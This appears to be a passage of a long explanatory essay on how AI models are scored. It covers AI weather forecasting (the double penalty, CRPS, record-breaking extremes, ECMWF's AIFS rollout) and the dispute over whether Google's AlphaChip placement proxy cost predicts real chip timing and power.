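A physics model has a similar advantage when evaluators score it against its own analysis. Lang and Magnusson give an example in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. AIFS ENS is a version of ECMWF's AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), that produces an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts for the same period. In the first days of the forecast, AIFS ENS could look worse than the physics-based ensemble when scored against ECMWF's analyses, but this disadvantage disappeared when both were scored against measurements from weather stations and balloons.

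The physics ensemble can also score better at stations. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared the two ensembles' wind forecasts with readings from 9,246 stations in the autumn of 2025. The AI ensemble's middle forecast had an average error about 3% larger than the physics ensemble's. Both ensembles did worse than climatology, which in this study meant the station's own last 50 readings.

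The likely reason is that a station stands at one spot, while a forecast value describes a grid cell about 9 kilometres wide in the physics model and 30 in the AI model. A station on a ridge, for example, is windier than the cell around it. Kocsis and Baran used the previous 60 days of forecasts and readings to correct each model's systematic errors. The corrected forecasts beat climatology up to about day 11, and the physics model was clearly more accurate than the AI model only in the first days. A wind-farm operator who makes such corrections would see little difference between the two models, but would have a reason to choose the physics model if using the raw output.

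Even this ranking may not hold everywhere. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee, which represents the countries that use its forecasts, found AIFS ahead on wind speed, especially over Europe. The committee also found that AIFS's advantage was larger over flat terrain.

### The double penalty

RMSE would be flawed even if the reference were perfect. Suppose a storm of strength 10 will hit one of two neighbouring grid cells, A or B, with equal probability, and the other cell will stay calm. A sharp forecast puts the whole storm in A. Half the time it is exactly right. The other half, it predicts a storm in A that does not come and misses the one in B, so the squared errors add up to 10² + 10² = 200. The expected squared error, summed over both cells, is therefore 100.

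A blurred forecast predicts a storm of strength 5 in each cell. It is always wrong by 5 in both cells, so its squared errors add up to 25 + 25 = 50. This expected squared error is half that of the sharp forecast, even though the blurred forecast describes weather that cannot happen.

Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and knew about it long before machine learning. A physics model with a finer grid could produce realistic storms in slightly wrong places and score worse than a coarse model that produced no storm. This complicated evaluation but did not change the forecasts, because the model's equations determined those. But if developers train an AI model to minimise squared error, the training pushes it towards blurred forecasts.

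Subich and colleagues show how strong the push is with a simple model. Scale the real weather pattern so that its standard deviation is 1. Let the forecast have standard deviation σ, which measures how much it varies, and let its correlation with the real pattern be ρ. Then

expected squared error = σ² + 1 − 2σρ

For a given correlation ρ between forecast and reality, the mean squared error is lowest when the forecast's variability σ, as a fraction of the real variability, equals ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, a forecast with realistic variability (σ = 1) has an error of 0.8 times the real variance, while one with only 60% of the real variability has an error of 0.64. If the correlation is zero, the realistic forecast scores 2 and a flat forecast of the climatological average scores 1. A model that kept producing realistic storms after losing all skill would therefore have an RMSE about 41%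 higher than climatology's.

Small features become unpredictable sooner than large ones, so they fade from forecasts first. In GraphCast's five-day forecasts, patterns with a wavelength of about 1,250 kilometres have already lost a quarter of their energy, though the model's grid points are less than 30 kilometres apart. This explains why AI models can predict a storm's path well but its strength poorly. The blur hardly affects the winds that steer a hurricane, which extend over thousands of kilometres, but it weakens the hurricane itself, which is much smaller. For Hurricane Ian in 2022, GraphCast's five-day forecast placed the storm within about 125 kilometres of its actual position but made it unrealistically weak.

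### Scoring a range of possibilities

A forecaster who does not know which cell the storm will hit could simply say so, for instance with an ensemble in which one member puts the storm in A and another puts it in B. The usual score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For an ensemble of M members x₁ to x_M and an outcome y, it is

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |x_m − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ |x_m − x_j|

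The first term is the average distance between the members and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between members, counting every ordered pair, including each member with itself. Lower scores are better. Spreading the members out increases the second term, which lowers the score, but too much spread increases the first term by more.

In cell A, the two members predict 10 and 0. Whether or not the storm comes, one member is right and the other is off by 10, so the first term is 5. The distances between members add up to 20, and dividing by 2M² = 8 gives 2.5. The ensemble therefore scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, and it scores the same in cell B. A single forecast has no second term, so its CRPS is its absolute error.

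| Forecast | Expected squared error, both cells together | Expected CRPS per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Storm of 10 in A | 100 | 5 |
| Blur of 5 in each cell | 50 | 5 |
| Two members, one storm in each cell | 50 (for the members' average) | 2.5 |

The members' average is the same as the blur, so RMSE cannot tell the ensemble and the blur apart, while CRPS can.

Absolute error alone would not solve the problem, because it can favor a forecast of no storm at all. If the storm is equally likely to hit any of four cells, forecasting no storm gives a total absolute error of 10, while a sharp forecast and an even blur each have an expected error of 15. Masi and Balestriero note that developers trained FuXi, one of the leading models, on absolute error.

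CRPS is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, without overstating or understating their confidence.

The formula is slightly unfair to small ensembles. Two members drawn at random would put the storm in the same cell half the time and score 3.75 on average, while a very large ensemble drawn the same way would score 2.5. Loveday and Hertneky use a "fair" version that replaces M² with M(M − 1) in the second term, so that a small random ensemble gets the same score, on average, as a very large one.

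### Two ways to train without the blur

Subich and colleagues kept the single forecast and changed the objective. They first split the squared error into two parts, which in the simple model above are

(σ − 1)² + 2σ(1 − ρ)

The first part penalises the wrong amount of variability, and the second penalises patterns in the wrong place. But the second part is multiplied by σ, so a network can reduce it by predicting weaker patterns. The researchers replaced that σ with the larger of σ² and 1, which removes the benefit. When ρ is 0.6, the forecast with realistic variability still scores 0.8, but the damped one now scores 0.96 instead of 0.64. In the real model, they applied this separately to each wavelength, because large patterns are more predictable than small ones.

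They then retrained an existing GraphCast model with the new loss, which took only about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor. They report that its effective resolution improved from 1,250 kilometres to 160. The improvement is large but not exactly eightfold, because the two figures use different definitions. The first is the wavelength at which the forecasts have lost a quarter of their energy. The retrained model loses little energy at any scale, so the researchers instead used the wavelength below which its long forecasts have too much energy.

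Sharper forecasts could be worse if the added detail were noise. To test this, the team combined nine forecasts, started 12 hours apart, into a makeshift ensemble. The ensemble's CRPS improved, while the RMSE of its average hardly changed. For tropical cyclones in the summer of 2022, the retrained model predicted storm positions as accurately as before and no longer increasingly underestimated storm strength at longer range.

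Most developers have instead moved to ensembles. ECMWF's AIFS ENS adds random noise inside the network, so each run gives a different forecast. At each training step, the network produces two ensemble members, and training adjusts it to lower their CRPS. Lang and Magnusson report that Google DeepMind's FGN and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 use the same approach. DeepMind's earlier GenCast uses diffusion, which starts from noise and refines it into a forecast, and this requires many runs of the network for each forecast step.

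CRPS also has a weakness when developers apply it cell by cell, because the score doesn't depend on whether the values in different cells can occur together. Suppose one ensemble member puts a storm in both A and B and the other has no storm at all. Neither can happen, but each cell still has one member at 10 and one at 0, so the ensemble scores 2.5, the same as the correct one. Scoring the average over the two cells would distinguish the ensembles. The true average is always 5, which both members of the correct ensemble match, while the impossible members give 10 and 0. In May 2026, ECMWF introduced a second version of AIFS ENS, which replaced the CRPS loss with a multi-scale loss that scores forecasts at several spatial scales.

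### Record-breaking weather

Forecasts matter most before extreme events, and these are too rare to affect an average much. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested the AI models on weather more extreme than anything in the models' main training data. They found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month in every land grid cell outside Antarctica. They then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many of these were set by the same weather events, since one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells.

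They compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most forecast ranges, and all three AI models were better on wind. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES beat all three at almost every range. The gap was widest in the first days and narrowed after day five.

The AI models' forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They also predicted too few records. HRES had a much smaller bias and predicted about the right number. The researchers conclude that the AI models behave as if they had a soft upper limit near the most extreme weather in their training data, while physical equations have no such limit.

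The double penalty could account for part of this. In Subich and colleagues' simple model, the forecast with the lowest squared error predicts on average only ρ² times the real departure from normal. Its shortfall therefore grows in proportion to the size of the extreme, even if the AI model was trained on many similar events. But the AI models fell furthest behind in forecasts for the next day or two, which are so accurate that hedging would do little to reduce the error. This supports the explanation that the models have trouble extrapolating.

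The main comparison scores the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis. This is standard practice, but the two references differ widely in how many record-breaking events they contain. ECMWF's analysis, which is finer-grained, has about three times as many cold records in 2020 as ERA5 and more than six times as many wind records. The team therefore repeated the test with ECMWF's analysis as the reference for every model, using versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to start from it, and HRES again performed best.

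That repeat test should have favoured GraphCast in one respect, because Google DeepMind had fine-tuned this version on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. GraphCast still lost, so it is harder to blame the whole gap on weather that the model had never seen.

AI models tend to share errors, so if several of them fail to predict a record, that is weaker evidence against it than the same number of independent forecasts would be. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models tended to get the same records wrong, possibly because they all learned from ERA5. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, compared ten AI models of very different designs and estimated that they shared about half of their error variance one day ahead and about 60% at five days.

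### The forecaster's dilemma

If a test includes only extremes that occurred, a model can do well on it by always predicting extremes. Suppose that each day a town has a 10% chance of reaching 40 degrees and otherwise reaches 30. A careful forecaster always predicts 31, which minimizes the expected squared error, while an alarmist always predicts 40. On the days that reach 40, the alarmist has no error and the careful forecaster is off by 9 degrees. Over all days, however, the careful forecaster's RMSE is 3 degrees and the alarmist's is about 9.5.

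Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster who expects such a test has to choose between an honest forecast and a good score. The dilemma could explain the result on records if HRES predicted records too often, but Zhang and colleagues give good evidence that it does not. Its errors over all weather are similar in size to those of the AI models, and apart from a slight excess of heat records at short range, it predicts about as many records as occur. HRES also did better on a measure that counts both false alarms and misses.

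The team added a test that selects cases by forecast instead of outcome. Loveday and Hertneky had criticised an earlier version of the study for selecting cases in which either the forecast or the outcome was extreme, which does not remove the dilemma. In the published version, the test uses only cases where both HRES and GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES again had the lower error. This check is limited because GraphCast's main fault was failing to predict records, and the test leaves out every record it missed.

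Loveday and Hertneky recommend keeping all the days and changing the score. Their threshold-weighted CRPS treats every value below a chosen threshold as equal to the threshold. With a threshold of 35 degrees in the town above, a forecast of 30 on a day that reaches 28 gets no penalty, while a false alarm of 40 and a missed 40 each get a penalty of 5. The alarmist has an expected score of 4.5, and a forecaster who never predicts heat gets 0.5. An ensemble with one member in ten at 40 degrees gets 0.45, the best of the three. Its lead over never predicting heat is small, so evaluators need many cases to detect skill at forecasting rare events.

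They used this score to compare GraphCast with HRRR, an American physics model with grid points 3 kilometres apart. The test covered 973 forecasts of rain in the United States between January 2022 and August 2024. To reduce the double penalty, they treated all of a model's grid cells in a box around each station as an ensemble, using the same box size for both models. HRRR was better on rain of all amounts throughout the 48 hours of the test, but on the heaviest 1% only at short range.

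Here the physics model led on the average but lost most of its lead on the extremes, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because the heaviest 1% of rainfall includes many events well within the range of the training data, and Zhang and colleagues did not test rain. Olivetti and Messori had also found AI models competitive on fairly common extremes of temperature and wind, though they mostly selected the cases by outcome. The size of the box also mattered. When Loveday and Hertneky compared single grid cells, GraphCast did better on heavy rain at every forecast range, probably because HRRR incurred the double penalty.

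### Newer models and recent storms

The AI models in the records study date from 2023, and developers trained them to give a single forecast. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Leonardo Olivetti, who did not take part in the study, calling them an "older generation". He says the makers of newer probabilistic models claim that these capture extremes better. Sebastian Engelke, who co-wrote the study, agrees that ensembles are more likely to include a record and says researchers should test them. But the study warns that the newer models learn from the same ERA5 data and probably have similar trouble with unprecedented weather.

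Evidence from recent storms partly supports the newer models. *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts* (Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) examined how AIFS handled two Atlantic storms, Éowyn in January 2025 and Amy in October 2025. AIFS predicted the storms' tracks and the overall shape of their fronts well, but underestimated the strongest winds. The version with probabilistic training was more realistic than the single-forecast version, but did not fully correct this error.

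Forecasts of mountain rain gave a similar result. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought as much as 446 millimetres of rain in 24 hours to parts of the southern Alps. Lang and Magnusson report that both of ECMWF's ensembles warned early of a possible extreme event but predicted too little rain, and that AIFS ENS fell further short. They suspect this was because of its coarser grid, which would be a separate problem from the training objective.

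The AI model has sometimes done better on heat. When temperatures rose sharply in France on 30 April 2025, AIFS ENS came closer to the observed values than the physics ensemble, which was too cool even a day ahead. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan report in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that AIFS also accurately forecast the January 2025 snowfall on the US Gulf Coast four days ahead, an event they say occurs about once in 100 years. They take this as a sign that the model has learned some atmospheric physics, but concede that the single-forecast version still struggles with small-scale extremes.

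These are a handful of events, mostly chosen by the organisation that built the model. Garg and colleagues made a broader comparison, which included AIFS ENS and FourCastNet 3, and found that the AI models' forecasts fell further short the more extreme the event was. They didn't include a physics model, so their results don't show whether the newer AI models have caught up with HRES on record-breaking events.

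### How ECMWF put an AI model into operation

In 2018 ECMWF described its established procedure for changing its physics model. Staff test each proposed change on its own in a reduced version of the system, then merge the accepted changes and test them together at full resolution with a range of scores. They judge a new version ready if it improves the forecasts or makes the model more realistic. The second condition matters because a more realistic model can have a higher RMSE due to the double penalty.

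*AIFS* (2024) describes how ECMWF built its AI system for operational use from the start and checked it with its existing verification tools. AIFS then ran as an experiment for some months while ECMWF refined it with its member states. Some of the repairs fixed faults that would barely affect an average error. For instance, the model had produced too much light rain, and the developers added limits that keep rainfall from going below zero and snowfall from exceeding total precipitation.

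On 25 February 2025, ECMWF made the single-forecast version operational, meaning it supports the model around the clock. AIFS ENS followed on 1 July. ECMWF kept the physics model running beside them, so it did not require either one to beat the physics model on everything. An AI forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based forecast, so running both uses little more energy than running the physics model alone. When AIFS ENS became operational, ECMWF said its users would decide which forecasts suited their needs.

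To make that choice, users need to know where each model is weak. Lang and Magnusson list several faults of AIFS ENS, including traces of false rain in deserts and unrealistic cold around the Red Sea after day seven. In October 2025, the Technical Advisory Committee welcomed the AI forecasts and noted that they led on many variables. It also noted that AIFS placed tropical cyclones more accurately than the physics model but predicted their intensity less accurately. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's errors were 5 to 15% lower than the physics model's for most variables, but the physics model was still indispensable for fine detail.

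AIFS also depends on the physics system for its starting conditions. When ECMWF prepared a new version of the physics model for May 2026, it found that AIFS ENS did worse when it started from the new version's analyses. ECMWF fine-tuned the AI model on data from the new version, published scorecards for January to March 2026 and upgraded both systems on 12 May. Users could test the new physics forecasts from February, but the AI forecasts only from 14 April.

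## Does a lower placement score give a better chip?

Chip designers can judge a layout within hours by running software that completes the design and calculates its speed and power use. This is too slow for a system that learns by trying tens of thousands of layouts, so its developers give it a quick estimate to minimise instead.

The layouts come from macro placement, an early step in designing a block of a chip. A block can contain several hundred macros, large ready-made components such as memories, and many thousands of standard cells, the small logic gates. A macro placer decides where each macro goes, then other programs place the standard cells, lay out the wires that distribute the clock signal, route the remaining wires, and resize or add cells to speed up slow connections. Designers learn the block's power, performance and area (PPA) only after all these steps. In *PPAPlace* (Chen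 and Han, 2026), reaching that point took an average of 3.7 hours per layout across ten circuits. The final figures are a design tool's calculations, not measurements of a manufactured chip, but researchers in this field treat them as the ground truth.

### What Google's system minimises

In 2021, Google researchers described in *Nature* a system, later renamed AlphaChip, that learns macro placement by reinforcement learning, trying many layouts and adjusting itself to get a higher reward. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025) explain the released version in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. The system lays a grid over the block, groups the standard cells into clusters, and places the macros one by one, each at the centre of a grid square. A separate routine then positions the clusters by letting connected components attract each other and overlapping ones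 repel. Finally, the system calculates a proxy cost for the whole layout, and its reward is the negative of that cost.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, had to reverse-engineer part of the calculation. They give the cost as

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

The wirelength term is an estimate because no wires exist yet. For each net (a set of points that have to be wired together), the program draws the smallest rectangle that encloses all the points and adds its width to its height. If the rectangle is 3 units wide and 4 high, the estimate is 7. The program divides each result by the width plus the height of the whole block and averages over all nets. Density is the average fullness of the most crowded 10% of grid squares. For congestion, the program compares the wiring that has to cross each square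 with the room available, and averages the worst 5% of values.

The formula has no term for timing, and its weights differ between sources. The *Nature* paper gives 0.01 for both density and congestion, while the released code uses 1.0 for density and 0.5 for congestion. Cheng and colleagues used 0.5 for both on the advice of Google engineers. With these weights, wirelength usually makes up less than a sixth of the total.

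Researchers use a proxy because it is faster to compute. A learning system needs thousands of examples, while standard tools take several hours to evaluate a single layout, according to *On Joint Learning for Solving Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2021). The recommended settings for Google's released code produce about 51,000 layouts per training run. At 3.7 hours each, one machine would need more than 21 years to evaluate them.

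### How designers measure timing

A chip works in steps set by its clock, and each signal has to arrive before the next step. *Timing-Driven Logic Remapping with Local Physical Context* (2026) defines a signal's slack as its required arrival time minus its actual arrival time. Negative slack is a violation. The worst negative slack is the largest violation, and the total negative slack is the sum of all violations. If three signals have slacks of +0.20, −0.05 and −0.10 nanoseconds, the worst negative slack is −0.10 and the total is −0.15, because the total leaves out the early signal's positive slack.

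These two measures can rank layouts differently. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Google's first account of its method, compares three layouts of one block. The learned layout had the smallest worst violation, 59 picoseconds, but the largest total, 170 nanoseconds. The layout from RePlAce, an academic program, had the largest worst violation, 97 picoseconds, but the smallest total, 6.6 nanoseconds. A designer could reasonably prefer either, depending on whether a few very late signals or many slightly late ones are easier to fix.

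### Six layouts of one processor

Cheng and colleagues compared six layouts of BlackParrot, an open-source processor with four cores and 220 macros, using an open model of a 45-nanometre manufacturing process. Two came from Google's system, one trained from scratch and the other starting from Google's pre-trained version. A third came from simulated annealing, an old method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps those that lower the proxy cost, the same measure Google's system uses. The other three came from a human expert, a commercial placer and RePlAce. The researchers put every layout through the same commercial software for the remaining steps.

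| Layout | Proxy cost | Routed wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total timing violation (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 |
| Google's system, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 |
| Google's system, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | 1,203 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 |
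| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 |

The layout with the lowest proxy cost has the worst timing, and the one with the highest cost has the best timing. In 13 of the 15 pairs of layouts, the one with the lower cost has the larger timing violation.

Annealing and the human expert have the same wirelength term in the placement score, 0.054, so the whole difference between their scores comes from density and congestion. Yet the human layout ended up with 10% less wire, and the software routed both layouts without breaking any of the manufacturer's spacing rules. The human layout therefore got a worse score because of crowding that caused no routing failure.

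Some of this is due to the weights. With the 0.01 weights from the *Nature* paper, the commercial placer and annealing roughly tie for first, and the human layout rises from sixth to fourth. This ranking is more sensible, but it still puts the layout with by far the largest timing violation near the top.

BlackParrot is a striking example of a wider pattern. Cheng and colleagues tested three designs in three manufacturing processes, and the layout with the lowest cost did not have the smallest total violation in any of the nine combinations. The human layout had the highest cost in seven of the nine, and in five of those seven it also had the smallest total violation or tied for it.

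These comparisons mix methods with different aims. A human expert does not try to minimise the proxy cost, and may use knowledge of how data moves through the design, which the formula ignores. The score could still be a good guide for choosing among layouts from a single method, which is how Google's system uses it during training.

### Thirty layouts from one method

To test this, Cheng and colleagues took 30 layouts that Google's system had produced for Ariane, a smaller processor, in a model of a 7-nanometre process. All had a proxy cost below 1.0. They compared the ranking by cost with the rankings by final results, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of layout pairs that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite order. A value of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means that using the cost to pick the better of two layouts is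 no more accurate than guessing.

| Final result | Rank correlation with proxy cost | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wire length | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.32 | 66% |
| Total timing violation | 0.09 | 55% |
| Worst timing violation | 0.05 | 53% |

With 30 layouts, chance can easily produce values of up to about 0.25 in either direction, so the links with wire length and power are probably real. The study found no clear link with timing, though it could have missed a weak one.

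Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, three of the Google researchers behind the method, had already criticised an earlier version of this test in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). That version used 15 layouts of Ariane in the 45-nanometre process, all with a cost below 0.9. They noted that most of the correlations between total cost and final results were positive, though weak. They objected that the test covered only one design in an old process, for which the weights probably needed adjusting, and that the 0.9 cutoff excluded most of the results in the main comparison of the paper that reported the test.

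The newer study addresses the complaint about the old process, but it still covers only one design and has a cutoff. A cutoff tends to lower a correlation because it removes the bad layouts that are easiest to tell from good ones by score. But it suits the final decision designers face, when they choose among layouts that all look good.

### Nine runs of the same system

Cheng and colleagues also trained Google's system from scratch nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane. The proxy cost averaged 0.949, with a standard deviation of 0.010, about 1% of the mean. The total timing violation averaged 160 nanoseconds, with a standard deviation of 88, about 55% of the mean, and ranged from 60 to 355. Runs differ even when they start from the same random seed (the number that sets the system's random choices), and three runs with one seed ended with total timing violations of 164, 228 and 355 nanoseconds.

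The proxy cost tracks timing more closely in the published figures for these nine runs than in the 30-layout study. The run with the lowest cost also had the smallest timing violation, and the rank correlation between cost and total violation is 0.72. For ten runs of simulated annealing on the same design, it is 0.29. Both samples are small, but they suggest that the cost may contain some information about timing when the method and the design stay the same.

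Even so, a designer could hardly use such small differences. The nine costs lie between 0.934 and 0.965, and one run at 0.964 had violations of 355 nanoseconds while another at 0.965 had 164. If someone compared two placement methods using one run of each, repeating the comparison could easily reverse the result.

### ChiPBench and other designs

The studies by Cheng and colleagues concentrate on a few processors and on Google's system. In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) introduced a broader test called ChiPBench, running six AI placement methods on 20 circuits and judging them by the finished designs. They found the final PPA unsatisfactory and blamed this partly on the methods' tendency to overlook the regularity of a layout and the flow of data through it. According to Chen and Han, all six did worse than Hier-RTLMP,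 the macro placer in the open-source design software OpenROAD, which takes the design's structure and data flow into account. In ChiPBench, the correlation between the estimated wirelength of the macros and the worst negative slack was −0.08. If shorter wires reliably gave better timing, it would be close to −1, because slack becomes more negative as timing violations grow. An earlier version of the ChiPBench paper (2024) notes that a method can lead on an intermediate measure and still produce an unsatisfactory final design.

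Some evidence is more favourable to wirelength. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025), which compares general-purpose search methods on chip placement, reports that routed wirelength has a correlation of −0.10 with worst slack but −0.65 with total slack, so less wire went with a smaller total timing violation. However, routed wirelength is not available during placement. Circuit size could also explain part of the correlation if the calculation pooled circuits of different sizes, because larger circuits have both more wire and more signals that can be late.

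The estimate that placers use can fail to predict even the final wire length. *EGGPlacer* (2026) compared four settings of one placement system across several circuits. The correlation between the wirelength estimate for the macros and the final length was −0.47, so settings with lower estimates tended to end up with more wire. When the researchers took the estimate after another program had placed the standard cells, the within-circuit correlation averaged +0.52.

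### Why shorter wires can make a slower chip

Total wirelength counts every wire equally, while timing depends on the few paths whose signals arrive last. Suppose a block has 1,000 wires, each 1 millimetre long, and ten of them form a path whose signal barely arrives within the clock cycle. A new layout shortens 900 of the other wires by 0.1 millimetres each and lengthens each of the ten by 2 millimetres. The total falls from 1,000 millimetres to 930, so the wirelength score improves by 7%. But the critical path has grown from 10 millimetres to 30, and its signal is now late. The 900 shorter wires don't make up for this, because their signals already arrived on time.

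*Mixed-Size Placement Initialization via Stiefel-Manifold Sequential Subspace Optimization* (2026) reports that giving an existing placer better starting positions consistently reduced the length of routed wire but increased the worst timing violation on Ariane. The researchers had expected such trade-offs because their method optimises only an approximation of wirelength.

Routing adds another source of error, because the rectangle estimate assumes that a wire can take a direct route when a macro may block it. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) notes that the macro positions with the shortest estimated wirelength can force wires into detours. Its placement method considers routing and data flow instead of optimising wirelength, yet it often produced shorter routed wires. The advantage was smaller on two designs where macros cover only 14% and 31% of the area, because there was more room for later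 steps to make up for a mediocre placement.

The later steps also alter the circuit. Software adds cells to strengthen weak signals and enlarges other cells to make them faster, so some of the harm from a poor placement can appear as extra power or area instead of late signals. *See it to Place it* (2026) argues for judging macro placers by wirelength because final timing and power also depend on choices in all the later steps. Many academic test circuits also lack the data needed for a timing analysis. These are good reasons to report wirelength when studying a placement algorithm, but they don't help a chip designer, who has to accept or reject the finished block.

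### What a cheap score is still good for

Goldie and colleagues argue that weak proxies are common in machine learning. For example, developers train language models to predict the next word, although that is not what users want from them. A weak proxy can be useful early in a search, when most candidates are poor. In a 2023 study, Cheng and colleagues randomly swapped macros of the same size in layouts made by Google's system. This lengthened the routed wire by an average of 16% for Ariane and 34% for BlackParrot. For MemPool Group, a larger design, the software could not complete any of the swapped layouts. The researchers do not give proxy costs for the swapped layouts, but a wirelength estimate should be enough to reject many layouts this bad without hours of routing.

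A placement score that can be used to reject bad layouts may still not identify the best of the good ones, and choosing the lowest score from thousands of layouts can make it an even less reliable guide to quality. Designers therefore need a separate acceptance test. According to Goldie and colleagues, Google ran one in May 2020 on 20 blocks of its AI chips. For each block, the engineer responsible for placing it ranked anonymous layouts by their final results, and seven experts reviewed the rankings before anyone revealed which method had produced which layout. Layouts from the machine-learning method came first most often, followed by those from human experts. These rankings do not depend on the placement score, but researchers dispute whether Google's published comparisons used strong enough competing methods and whether others can reproduce them.

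Another option is a check that falls between the instant estimate and the full evaluation. Chen and Han made 20 layouts of each of their ten circuits by changing the settings of Hier-RTLMP. They then measured how well the results at each stage predicted the final ranking by worst timing violation.

| Stage | Average time per layout | Average rank correlation with final worst slack |
|---|---|---|
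| Wirelength estimate | Under 1 minute | −0.03 |
| Timing analysis before the clock wiring | 5 minutes | 0.05 |
| After the clock wiring | 8 minutes | 0.38 |
| After global routing (approximate wire routes) | 12 minutes | 0.86 |
| After detailed routing | 3.7 hours | 1 (the reference) |

Global routing assigns each wire an approximate route and leaves the exact tracks for later. After this step, the correlation was at least 0.78 on every circuit. At these speeds, a designer with 100 promising layouts could compare them in 20 hours on one machine instead of about 15 days. The result comes from one placer and one set of design tools, so a company would need to check that it holds for its own placer and tools.

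Even a 12-minute check is too slow to run at every step of a search, so Chen and Han trained a neural network to predict the results after global routing from the positions of the macros and standard cells. Its rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.31 with the true ones, which means it put about 65% of pairs in the right order. When trained instead on timing estimates from before routing, the same network reached only 0.13. The prediction is much less accurate than the 12-minute check, but a placer can use it, unlike wirelength, to determine which way to move components to improve timing. On five circuits that the network had not seen in training, placement guided by it improved the worst slack by an average of 22% and the total slack by 51% compared with Hier-RTLMP.

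*Expertise Can Be Helpful for Reinforcement Learning-Based Macro Placement* (Gao, 2026) instead describes a system that copies how human experts work. Experts complete a design, look at its final results and revise the layout, and the system learns from the same kind of feedback. Its total negative slack was on average about 33% better than the next best method's, and its worst slack was about 8% better.

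## What must a chip design beat before it is called superhuman?

In June 2021, AlphaChip's developers wrote in *Nature* that it could lay out a chip block in under six hours, with results "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported that it outperformed two automatic methods, simulated annealing and the academic program RePlAce. By 2024, Goldie and colleagues were calling the layouts "superhuman", which is a stronger claim because matching an engineer's layout is no longer enough.

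Specialists have reached opposite conclusions about AlphaChip, even though there are engineers' layouts to compare against. They disagree about which alternatives it had to beat and whether its critics ran it properly.

### How a weak rival inflates a result

A percentage improvement depends as much on the method used for comparison as on the new method. For the BlackParrot chip design in the 45-nanometre process, Google's pre-trained system produced a layout with 31% less wire than the same system did without pre-training. But that layout had 24% more wire than RePlAce's and 43% more than a commercial placer's. A report that gave only the 31% figure would be accurate, but its readers would not know that better layouts existed.

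Programs that all use "simulated annealing" can differ in strength, so a claim to have beaten the method means little without the settings and the amount of computing used. In Google's 2021 comparison, the annealing program could swap, shift or mirror macros. In 2022 another group at Google argued that a better implementation of annealing would beat AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues followed that group's description, which adds two more kinds of change and two ways of arranging the macros at the start. For their 2025 study they also ran 80 searches in parallel and paused them nine times to replace the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight. Compared with their own 2023 annealing program, this improved the proxy cost by an average of 9% on three designs, and by 26% on one of them, with a quarter of the processors.

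The version of RePlAce that Google used is also in dispute. It was a standalone version that the program's maintainers retired in January 2021, five months before the *Nature* paper came out. But Google had first described its method publicly in April 2020, before that version was retired, and Goldie and colleagues say they checked the settings with Andrew Kahng, the senior author of RePlAce, who later became one of AlphaChip's main critics.

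The *Nature* comparison left out commercial tools, which may have been the strongest rivals. Google had tested two of them in its blind study of May 2020. Engineers preferred AlphaChip's layout on 13 of the 20 blocks and the first tool's on four. Against the second tool, they preferred AlphaChip's layout on 15 blocks and the tool's on one. Chance alone would rarely produce such lopsided results. However, the vendors' licences prohibit public comparisons, so Google did not name the tools, and outsiders cannot check whether it used them well.

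### What the critics and Google say

The critics say that well-run annealing, commercial tools and human experts produce better layouts, and that outsiders cannot repeat Google's work. Google released its code in 2022, but it supplied important parts, the proxy-cost calculation and the routine that positions clusters of standard cells, only in compiled form, so outsiders cannot read the code for them. Most of the blocks in the *Nature* results come from Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and remain private. Igor Markov, a co-author of the 2022 study, combined its results with those of Cheng and colleagues' 2023 study in a 2024 article in *Communications of the ACM*. He also accused the *Nature* authors of questionable research practices, including selective reporting.

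Goldie and colleagues deny this and say Markov gave no evidence. *Nature* investigated, reviewed the paper a second time and published an addendum rather than a correction in September 2024. Goldie and colleagues also reply that anyone can read all the code for the learning method and run the compiled parts, and that a separate team at Google reproduced the results before the release.

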